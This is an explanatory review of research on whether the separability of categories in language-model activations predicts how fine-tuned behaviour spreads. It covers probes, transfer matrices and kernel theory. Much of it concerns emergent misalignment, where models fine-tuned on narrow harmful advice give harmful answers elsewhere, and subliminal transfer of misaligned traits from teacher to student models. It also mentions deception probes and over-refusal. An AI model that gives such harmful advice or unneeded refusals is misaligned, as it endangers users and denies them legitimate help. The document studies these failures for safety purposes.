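# Does the separability of categories in a model's activations predict how behaviour generalises across them?

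## What does it mean for categories to be separable, and for behaviour to generalise?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes the next word from them. The numbers vary with the subject of the text, so a simple classifier given only these numbers can often tell whether the model is processing a medical question or a financial one. When it can, the two groups of questions are *separable* inside the model. If a developer trains the model to give reckless medical advice, its financial advice may become reckless too, in which case the behaviour has *generalised*, or it may stay as it was.

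Anyone who trains a model on narrow data would like to know in advance which of the two will happen, because they can't test the model on every kind of question it will receive. If learned behaviour tended to stay within its category when that category was far from the others, a map of the model's internal categories would help show where testing matters most. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small and mid-sized open models rather than the leading commercial systems.

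### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

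$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after the layer. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the state after that term is added. The MLP term, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting it. In most of the studies that follow, an *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt, where attention can bring in information from the whole prompt.

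In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the snapshot has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Two prompts can lie near each other or far apart, and a property such as harmfulness may vary along a *direction*, so that points further along it have more of the property. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts have directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all do. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the idea to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and represents categorical concepts as polytopes (many-dimensional solids with flat faces).

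The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one category's average activations from another's. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) averaged the activations of the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B over deceptive examples and over honest ones, and used the difference as a direction for deception.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them, regardless of their lengths. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost exactly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016 above or below zero, so a cosine of 0.3, which would be small in two dimensions, is far larger than chance would produce.

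### Probes and their scores

A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and assigns one label if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary between two clouds of points, one for each label.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little, because when the space has more dimensions than there are examples, a flat boundary can nearly always reproduce any labelling, even a random one. Researchers therefore report accuracy on examples held back from training. Bajwa and Poesio held back 20 per cent, but based their conclusions mainly on a harder test with examples from other datasets, because a probe can succeed on held-out examples by detecting something that merely accompanies deception in the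 training data.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a harmfulness probe gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. On the same scores, accuracy is four out of six with a threshold of 0.5 and five out of six with a threshold of 0.35.

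A high AUROC can come from superficial features of the prompts, such as particular words. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 training snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. On held-out prompts, the AUROC was already around 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. After a language model reworded the test prompts, the early figures fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which suggests that the directions had mostly picked up particular words. The post is exploratory, and the automatic filter on the forum LessWrong rejected it, so the exact numbers warrant some caution, but the check is a good one. Even a probe that detects the intended property shows only that the information is present, and Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it.

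### Making a category map

Training probes at every layer to classify prompts by topic or task gives a rough map of where categories are separable. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, ICML 2026) presents such a map for four instruction-tuned models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. Bouwens recorded residual-stream activations for 215 prompts in 16 task categories, standardised the activations to a common mean and spread, and trained 128 layer-wise linear probes across the four models. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable in earlier layers than others. The models differed more in their late layers, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B.

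Bouwens rightly advises reading the map only in broad bands of early, middle and late layers. With 16 categories, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting agreement between two models' rankings only if the rank correlation was about 0.65 or more (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The finer ordering also depended on how the activations were processed before probing. Rank agreement with the standard procedure fell to 0.287 on raw activations, and to 0.101 after scaling each activation to the same length. The study also used only 215 prompts, while models of this size have thousands of dimensions, so a perfect fit to the training prompts carries no information.

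Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the early separation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes a navigation task from a task on true-or-false expressions, which are similar to Bouwens's two early categories. The probe's accuracy is at its ceiling in every layer, partly because the two tasks use different words. It is also a simplification to say that a category "becomes decodable" at a single layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes concepts as emerging gradually over several neighbouring layers.

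There is much more evidence on the separation of topics themselves. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Mistral Small 3 with 24 billion, on abstracts of scientific papers from six fields. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, at each layer, the paper tested whether a flat boundary could completely separate one field's abstracts from the other's. Each pair had more than 31,000 abstracts, and the activations had at most 5,120 dimensions, so such a boundary was not guaranteed to exist. Two other fields were excluded because they had too few abstracts for a meaningful test.

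Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1 8B separated all 15 pairs at their best layers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B failed only on computer science against electrical engineering and systems science. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated eight pairs. The two smallest GPT-2 models separated none, though the classifier still put about 97 per cent of abstracts on the right side. The boundaries did not rest on jargon alone. In the two models that separated everything, most pairs stayed highly separable until Saglam and colleagues had masked the rarer words up to a threshold of 50 to 60 per cent. Computer science and electrical engineering merged at 10 per cent. Saglam and colleagues required only that a boundary exist for the abstracts they had, which is less demanding than accuracy on new ones.

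If a model separates every pair of topics, only the degree of separation could predict which categories will share a behaviour. But that degree depends on how it is measured. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) notes that probes and geometric distance can give different results. Two categories with nearly the same average activation may still differ reliably along one direction. A probe will find that difference, but it will barely affect the distance between the averages.

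### Changing what a model does

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's parameters, so its effects persist and can appear on inputs very different from the training data. Steering leaves the parameters alone and adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that adding one unit moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it, then varied the amount from −2 to +2 units. Steering tests whether a direction affects the output, which a probe alone cannot do.

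The best-known case of behaviour that generalises is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain also gives harmful answers in unrelated contexts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as emergent misalignment only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and a classifier places it outside the domain of the training data. If a model trained on risky financial advice gives a dangerous answer to a question about making money quickly, that answer does not count, because it falls within the training domain.

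Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended strongly on superficial characteristics of the datasets. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. That unevenness is what a category map could predict.

### Four quantities that are easily confused

Let A be medical questions, B financial questions, and harmfulness the property of interest. We can then measure four different things, which people often confuse.

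1. Whether a probe can tell A from B. Saglam and colleagues measured this for scientific fields, and harmfulness does not enter into it.
2. Whether harmfulness has the same direction in A as in B. Maruyama and Pace compared the directions of seven kinds of harm by cosine similarity. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse formed a fairly tight cluster, while privacy violations stood apart. All seven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts, which builds in some of the resemblance.
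3. Whether a harmfulness probe trained on A works on B, which is *probe transfer*. *Rift* (2026) reports an example with deception in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model: a probe trained on one subject area reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the others in all six combinations, though possibly by recognising a template that the deceptive examples shared.
4. Whether a model that learns to behave harmfully on A also does so on B, which is *behaviour transfer*. Measuring it means examining the model's answers, and the results for every combination of trained and tested category make up a transfer matrix.

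Only behaviour transfer concerns what the model does, while the other three describe its representations. Separability can vary independently of the rest. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 0 for medicine and 10 for finance, and the second is 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. A probe separates the topics perfectly, but harmfulness has the same direction in both, so a harmfulness probe trained on medicine works unchanged on finance. Suppose instead that harmfulness in finance lies along a third coordinate. The topics are as separable as before, but the two harmfulness directions are perpendicular and the medical probe is useless on finance.

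Probe transfer does not guarantee an effect on behaviour either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions common to many domains detected falsehood well, but directions specific to one domain worked better for changing the model's output.

### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that separation confines a learned behaviour to the category it was trained on. If medical and financial questions occupy different regions of activation space, fine-tuning on medical questions can change the model's answers to them without changing its answers to financial ones. A model that distinguishes the topics can learn the rule "be reckless when the question is medical". The behaviour should then change less in other categories the further they are from the trained one.

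The rival expectation is that a shared direction makes the behaviour generalise, however far apart the topics are. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice may push activations along a general direction of harmfulness, and it would then push activations for financial questions in much the same way, because they pass through the same layers. Two papers give this view some support. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* argues that different types of harm share a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and reports that three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations recur in every fine-tune it examined. If this view is right, generalisation should depend much more on the angle between the topics' harmfulness directions than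 on the distance between the topics.

The two expectations lead to opposite predictions for categories that are far apart in topic but close in their direction of harm. A training set of only reckless medical answers cannot be used to tell which expectation is right, because "be reckless about medicine" and "be reckless" fit it equally well.

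## Why might separability predict behaviour transfer, and why might it not?

Gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at one particular set of weights even when several rules fit the training data, and in a simple enough model we can calculate which rule those weights follow. Suppose that the activations are fixed and that training changes only a linear read-out, a vector of weights $w$ that turns an activation $h(x)$ into one number, such as a score for recklessness:

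$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Let $y$ be the target for a training input $x$, and let the loss be half the squared error. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\,(y - f(x))\,h(x)$ to the weights. The output on any other input $x'$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta f(x') = \eta\,(y - f(x))\;h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

Only the last factor, the inner product of the two activations, depends on $x'$. It equals their cosine similarity multiplied by both lengths. If it is positive, training on $x$ moves the output on $x'$ in the same direction as the output on $x$. If it is zero, the output on $x'$ doesn't change, and if it is negative, the output on $x'$ moves in the opposite direction.

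The squared distance between two activations is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. If all activations had the same length, categories that were further apart would have smaller inner products, and training on one would affect the other less. This is the basic reason to expect separability to predict behaviour transfer. But adding the same vector to every activation changes the inner products without changing the distances or the accuracy a probe can reach.

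### Two categories with a shared component

In this example with invented numbers, activations have two coordinates. Category A is centred at $(1, s)$ and category B at $(-1, s)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the categories, and the second is a component they share. The centres are 2 apart, ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so a probe separates the categories almost perfectly whatever the value of $s$.

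Now train a read-out to output 1 on A, starting from weights of zero and using no examples from B. Each update adds a multiple of $(1, s)$, so the weights can only grow along that line, and they stop at $(1, s)/(1+s^2)$, where the output on A reaches 1. The output on B is then

$$f(B) = \frac{s^2 - 1}{s^2 + 1}$$

| Shared component $s$ | Distance between centres | Angle between centres | Output on A | Output on B |
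|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 53° | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 127° | 1 | −0.6 |

These are the outputs at the category centres, and the noise changes them only slightly. Separability is the same in every row, but B picks up most of A's behaviour, none of it, or the reverse of it, depending on the row.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. If the two centres are $m + \delta$ and $m - \delta$, where $m$ is their midpoint and $\delta$ is half the difference between them, their inner product is $|m|^2 - |\delta|^2$. Transfer depends on both terms, but a probe that separates A from B relies only on $\delta$. Standardising activations subtracts their average, which removes most of the shared component, so a category map made from standardised activations, like Bouwens's map of 16 task categories, has lost much of the information relevant to transfer.

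Separation can still help predict transfer if the shared component stays the same. With $s$ fixed at 2 and the centres at $(\pm 0.5, 2)$, $(\pm 1, 2)$ or $(\pm 1.5, 2)$, the output on B falls from 0.88 to 0.60 to 0.28 as the categories move apart. A probe has an AUROC above 0.999 in all three cases, so distance would predict the order of transfer but the probe's score would not. This matters for language models because topic probes often score close to the maximum.

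### Contrast data

In the example so far, nothing in the training data says what should happen on B. *Contrast data* supply that information: they are examples from a second category on which the model should not show the behaviour. Take $s = 2$ again, the case in which B reached 0.6, and train the read-out to output 1 on A and 0 on B. The weights must satisfy

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1, \qquad -w_1 + 2w_2 = 0$$

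which gives $w = (0.5,\ 0.25)$. The behaviour now stays in A, although the activations are the same as before.

This solution needs the categories to be separable. If the centres were at $(\pm 0.1, 2)$, the first weight would have to be 5 instead of 0.5, and the read-out would amplify the noise to a spread of about 1.0, as large as the intended difference between A and B. In this model, separability makes a category-specific behaviour learnable, but whether the read-out learns it depends on the training data and the shared component.

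The length of training also matters. With equal numbers of A and B examples and a small learning rate, the weight on the shared coordinate converges four times as fast as the weight on the distinguishing one, so the output on B rises to about 0.24 before falling back to 0. If training stopped at that peak, the output on A would be about 0.61 and the model would show some of the behaviour on B, even though the training examples set the target for B at 0.

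### From a read-out to the whole network

Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a network. The argument survives if we replace each activation with a gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, which lists how strongly the output on $x$ responds to a small change in each parameter $\theta$. For a loss $L$, a gradient step on $x$ changes the output on $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,K(x, x'), \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

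*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced $K$ under that name. $K$ measures how much a parameter change that moves the output on one input also moves the output on another. For a linear read-out on fixed activations, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the activation itself, so $K$ is again the inner product of the two inputs' activations.

The formula holds for one small step. Predicting a whole training run from the initial kernel also requires $K$ to stay nearly constant. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in networks with infinitely wide layers, but in a real network $K$ changes during training. They also showed that when infinitely wide networks are trained with squared error, training converges fastest along the kernel's largest principal components. In the contrast example, the shared coordinate was the larger component.

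*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model that fills in missing words and has about 125 million parameters. The tests covered 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label. On 12 tasks, a classifier built from the kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning. On eight of those, fine-tuning also consistently met both conditions for kernel behaviour, which are that the outputs change roughly as the first-order formula predicts and that the kernel changes little. The first condition was lenient, because a linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

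Kernel behaviour was most common when the prompt turned the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank question, which the pretrained model could already partly answer. On TREC, a question-classification task whose prompt was just a colon, the kernel did much worse than fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to how far the model has to adapt. By that reasoning, the initial kernel may predict the result poorly when training turns a model that gives careful advice into one that gives harmful advice.

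Developers can keep fine-tuning closer to the linear regime by penalising distance from the pretrained weights, though too strong a penalty can make the model worse at its new task. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues bounded the gap between a model fine-tuned with such a penalty and its linearised version. They tested the theory on large language models with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such explicit penalty, so the linear approximation needs checking case by case.

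To forecast where a behaviour will spread, it may be enough that the inputs most affected early in training remain the most affected later, even if the kernel changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites work by Ren and Sutherland that found roughly this in language-model fine-tuning, where the relative influence of one example on others stayed fairly stable.

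### What an update does in a language model

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the error is a vector too. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one example on another into the similarity between them, the gap between prediction and target on the training example, and a normalisation term. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, separate the final read-out from the earlier layers. Let $u$ be a token that the model trains on and $o$ a token whose probability we observe. One training step changes the log-probability of $o$ by approximately

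$$\eta\left[(g_o\cdot g_u)(h_o\cdot h_u) + (W^\top g_o)^\top J_o J_u^\top (W^\top g_u)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the final activation and $W$ is the read-out matrix that converts it into a score for each token. Each token's entry in the vector $g$ is 1 if it is the target token and 0 otherwise, minus the model's predicted probability for that token, so $g$ shows which tokens training would make more or less likely. $J$ describes how the final activation changes with the parameters of the earlier layers.

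The first term is the earlier inner product multiplied by the alignment of the two errors, $g_o\cdot g_u$. Ren and colleagues report that the inner products of activations are typically positive, because language models' activations tend to point in broadly similar directions. In the two-category example, this corresponds to $s > 1$. The sign of the first term then usually depends on $g_o\cdot g_u$, which reflects whether training on $u$ raises the probability of the tokens that matter for $o$. Two easily separable topics can strongly affect each other if their answers use similar words.

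The second term covers changes in the earlier layers. After further simplification, it becomes the alignment of the errors mapped through $W$, multiplied by a sum of inner products of activations across layers (plus a small term for tokens that the two prompts share). This term lets training on one word affect different but related words. Because the sum runs across layers, a single layer's category map isn't enough to determine how much an update will spread.

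In one test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they ranked candidate training examples by predicted influence on a target and checked whether examples from the same class ranked first. On sentence-transformation tasks, a baseline that compared only embeddings had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.546, barely better than chance. The score that also used the errors reached 1.000. Examples in the same class shared many output tokens, which made the task easy for a score that uses outputs. The test also measured retrieval, so it does not establish how far behaviour would transfer.

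Ren and colleagues did measure behaviour. They trained a base model to answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU in a particular response format, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using either the same format or a different one. The model became much worse at following the answer instructions on MMLU when the formats matched, but largely kept its MMLU behaviour when they differed. It learned the mathematics in every setting. The two datasets were the same throughout, so their difference in subject matter cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Changing the format may affect both the similarity of the activations and the alignment of the errors, and the experiment does not isolate either.

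The same analysis can help with over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model refuses harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies an earlier version of the formula to over-refusal and proposes a contrastive method to reduce it. Here, harmful requests are category A and their harmless look-alikes are category B. The analysis considers only the first token of the response, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether the model refuses.

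Ren and colleagues found that, in a model not yet adapted to the new data, their approximate formula tracked the size of an effect well but often got its sign wrong. The sign shows whether a behaviour will spread or reverse, so this error limits the formula's use before fine-tuning starts. Training briefly on the new data corrected the error. The derivation also assumes a single step of plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update and can change the ranking of effects.

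### When two inputs have the same activation

Lack of separation imposes only one firm constraint. A read-out's outputs on two inputs can differ by at most the length of $w$ times the distance between their activations at the layer it uses. If those activations are identical, the outputs must be too, however long we train the read-out and whatever contrast data we add.

This argument applies only while the earlier layers stay fixed. Fine-tuning can change those layers so that the two inputs no longer have the same activation, and training on contrast data encourages this. Fine-tuning can also bring separate categories closer together (a later section covers the evidence for such changes). Two prompts could also match at the last token in a middle layer and still produce different answers, because attention in later layers can bring in information from other tokens. So if a probe fails to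 separate two categories at one layer, the model may still treat them differently.

### The shape of each category

So far each category has been little more than a point with some noise around it. Theories of representational geometry describe the shape of the whole cloud of activations. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measure separability by projecting the clouds at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical number $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time, so a lower value means that they are more separable. For $P$ clouds,

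$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ reflects how many directions each cloud spreads in, giving most weight to the points that most affect the boundary. $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of that spread relative to the cloud's centre. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds in ways that do little to separate them. Halving $D_{\text{eff}}$ halves $N_{\text{crit}}$ if $R_{\text{eff}}$ and $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ stay the same.

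A network that makes its training classes easier to separate may generalise worse to new ones. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, froze them, and then trained a new linear classifier on their activations for images from other classes. Networks with lower effective dimension or lower utility did worse on the new classes, although low dimension makes the original classes easier to separate. In five architectures, accuracy on the new classes correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with effective dimension, but at only 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on the original classes. Chou and colleagues attribute this to over-compressed networks relying on a few features that suit little beyond their training classes.

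They then compared older and newer versions of publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. The newer version of RegNet_Y 1.6GF had higher ImageNet accuracy than the older one (80.88 against 77.95 per cent), but a lower effective dimension (8.60 against 11.06) and lower accuracy on aircraft types (25.86 against 42.75 per cent). Choosing by effective dimension and utility identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy did so in 37 per cent.

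That contrast makes the geometric measures look somewhat better than they are. They favoured the older version for all but one of the networks, and according to the paper's figures, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The measures were also right in only five of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers. The experiments with CIFAR-10, where the researchers controlled the training, are better evidence.

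The finding did not extend to corrupted images of the original classes, for which ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. It also applies only to trained networks of similar accuracy, since untrained networks have a high effective dimension but generalise poorly. All the evidence comes from image models. The test let a new classifier learn from the new classes, so it measures how useful the activations remain for other distinctions, not whether a behaviour learned on one category appears unprompted on another.

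*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a broader theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung. Their formula predicts generalisation from dimension and three other properties: how closely the activity tracks meaningful variables, whether different variables have independent directions, and how distinct the signal is from noise. They tested it on artificial networks and on recordings from rats and monkeys. The independence of directions is the most relevant addition for behaviour transfer, because it covers the earlier case of a harmfulness direction that medicine and finance share.

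The four properties can trade off against one another, so two quite different representations may generalise equally well. Compressed representations work better when examples are scarce, but higher-dimensional ones gain the advantage as examples accumulate. Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred examples could therefore favour a different geometry from fine-tuning it on a hundred thousand.

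## How is behaviour transfer across categories tested?

Testing whether a category map predicts transfer requires a separate record of what the model does. The usual procedure fills in a transfer matrix:

1. Choose the categories, and write separate training and test prompts for each.
2. Measure how often the original model shows the behaviour on each category's test prompts. This is the baseline.
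3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to show the behaviour on category A.
4. Test that copy on every category, including A, and subtract the baselines. The results form row A of the matrix.
5. Return to the original model and repeat for B, C and the rest.

The diagonal cells of the matrix show how strongly each copy took up the behaviour in its own training category, and the other cells show how far the behaviour spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-category matrix for each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each matrix used 12 fine-tuned copies of the base model and 400 test prompts per category.

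Some copies learn the behaviour more strongly than others, so it helps to express the spread as a *transfer ratio*, the change on B divided by the change on A. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts in A and 3 per cent in B, and after fine-tuning on A the rates are 42 and 23 per cent. Then

$$R_{A\to B} = \frac{23 - 3}{42 - 2} = 0.5$$

so B picked up half as much of the behaviour as A. If each rate comes from 400 prompts, sampling error alone puts the ratio anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63. The ratio becomes useless when A itself hardly changes. It also depends on the scale: measured in log-odds instead of percentage points, the same four rates give 0.64. The raw rates should therefore appear next to any ratio.

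Each category needs its own baseline because an average over categories would hide differences between them. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it with the originals. Many categories of behaviour became riskier on average, but answers about copyright became safer in both families.

### Ruling out other explanations

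Fine-tuning on any data can change a model's behaviour, so experimenters should also train a copy of the model on harmless examples of the same length and format. A rise on B is weak evidence of transfer if harmless training produces one just as large.

Training data that appear harmless can still cause misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained on examples that were each appropriate in their own context carried the behaviour into contexts where it was wrong. On test prompts about gender equality, the misalignment rate rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers to mathematics problems written by misaligned copies of the same model, after a filter had removed bad answers. The fine-tuned model's average rate of harmful answers was 25.6 per cent, against 6.7 per cent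 for the original model. This is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's traits from data that show no sign of them. A harmless control should therefore use text from people or from an unmodified model.

Two runs on the same data can also end differently, because the order of the examples and some of the starting weights are random. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much of a difference between cells comes from this randomness. Askin and colleagues used one seed, so small differences in their matrices are weak evidence of a real effect.

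Some categories are also easier to learn than others. Askin and colleagues trained every copy for one pass through 4,100 examples, which may have left some copies with a weaker version of the behaviour. Comparing copies at the same training loss, or at the same change on the trained category, reduces this problem. Testing at several points during training is better still. In the two-category example with contrast data, the behaviour on B rose before it fell, so a single measurement could have been taken at either stage.

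Paraphrasing the test prompts helps detect transfer that depends on a shared phrase. Rewording similarly revealed that the early harmfulness probes on Olmo relied on particular wording. Askin and colleagues did not reword their test prompts, but they removed near-duplicates from each category.

A language model usually scores the answers, and it may score medical answers more strictly than financial ones. Askin and colleagues compared their judge with a human annotator on 400 responses. The two agreed on 88 per cent of summaries and 96 per cent of tutoring answers, with advice and critique in between, and a second judge's alignment scores correlated with the first's at 0.87. Refusals don't count towards the total, so a model that refuses 90 of 100 prompts and answers five of the other ten harmfully has a harmful-answer rate of 50 per cent rather than 5. Refusal rates should therefore accompany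 the matrix.

### Topic or task?

Earlier tests of emergent misalignment either pooled broad sets of prompts or mainly varied the topic within one kind of request, such as advice. Askin and colleagues varied the topic and the kind of request separately. Their 12 categories combine three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). In the harmful versions, the assistant might advise a patient to stop taking an antidepressant without seeing a doctor, and its summaries leave out the original passage's warnings.

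In all three models, the behaviour generally spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its domain. In their teacher-and-student experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the word probabilities of a teacher that gave bad medical advice, using ordinary prompts and filtered responses. The student answered harmfully on 85.8 per cent of medical-advice prompts. The rate was 63.5 per cent on financial-advice prompts, which shared the task, and 18.0 per cent on medical-summary prompts, which shared the domain.

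Summaries, however, leave a model less room to be harmful, because it must still summarise the passage. Even a student whose teacher had specialised in bad medical summaries reached only 30.8 per cent on them. The comparison therefore overstates how much the task matters, though 18.0 per cent is still well below 30.8. On a separate set of 240 prompts, Askin and colleagues balanced the four tasks for how much room each prompt left for a harmful answer, as rated by another language model, and the task pattern appeared there too.

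They also tested the idea on artificial data, where they could set the similarities themselves. A small GPT-2 model, trained from scratch, read sequences of made-up symbols. The domain determined which symbols tended to follow one another, and the task was a rule for choosing the answer from the sequence, such as "give the last item". Each task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily called one of them misaligned. After ten steps of training towards the misaligned answer on one task in one domain, the model gave that answer 84 to 93 percentage points more often on the same task in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. On the other tasks, the rate of misaligned answers rose by between about zero and 78 points, with the largest rises on tasks that had a similar rule.

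The artificial setting may exaggerate the role of the task, since every prompt began with symbols identifying the task but the model had to infer the domain. Even so, the two sets of results agree. A category map based on topic would place medical advice near medical summaries and far from financial advice, but the Llama student's behaviour followed the opposite pattern. A test that finds no relation between topic distance and transfer may therefore have used the wrong categories, and is weak evidence about category maps in general.

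The teacher-and-student experiments also complicate the labelling of rows. Using Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues trained a student on probabilities from one misaligned teacher and text from a model misaligned on a different category. The student's pattern of harmful behaviour followed the teacher's. When the teacher specialised in medical tutoring, the student's rate of harmful behaviour on medical tutoring was 65.2 per cent with text from that teacher and 61.5 per cent with text from a model specialised in sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model supplied the text, the rate was 5.0 per cent. The row label in such an experiment should therefore be the category on which the teacher learned the behaviour.

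Removing the harmful behaviour had a much more even effect across categories than training it in. Fine-tuning a misaligned copy of the model on good examples from almost any of the 12 categories brought harmful answers close to zero in every category. The distances between categories in the original model were the same in both experiments, so distance alone cannot explain the difference.

### Training on one kind of harm and testing on others

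Safe behaviour also spread widely in an experiment with a different design. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but had not learned to refuse. It gave harmful answers to 92.1 per cent of 240 test requests. They fine-tuned copies of this model on 500 helpful examples and 500 safe responses to one type of request, either harassment or illegal activity. A larger model had written the safe responses by revising harmful ones according to one of four sets of ethical principles, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue or subordination to humans.

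The main test used categories that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Two language models checked 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and flagged two. They also checked 700 illegal-activity prompts for misinformation and flagged none.

| Trained on | Tested on | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Chemical and biological harms | 97.6% | 31.9–44.3% | 0.63–0.79 |
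| Illegal activity | Misinformation | 90.7% | 13.3–28.9% | 0.78–0.91 |

The ranges cover the four sets of principles, and each ratio is a fall divided by the fall in the trained category. Del Pinal and colleagues chose these pairs because they were far apart in meaning, so the results are evidence against the idea that a behaviour stays close to the topic it was trained on. But they did not measure activations, and two categories with distant meanings may still share an activation direction that matters for refusal.

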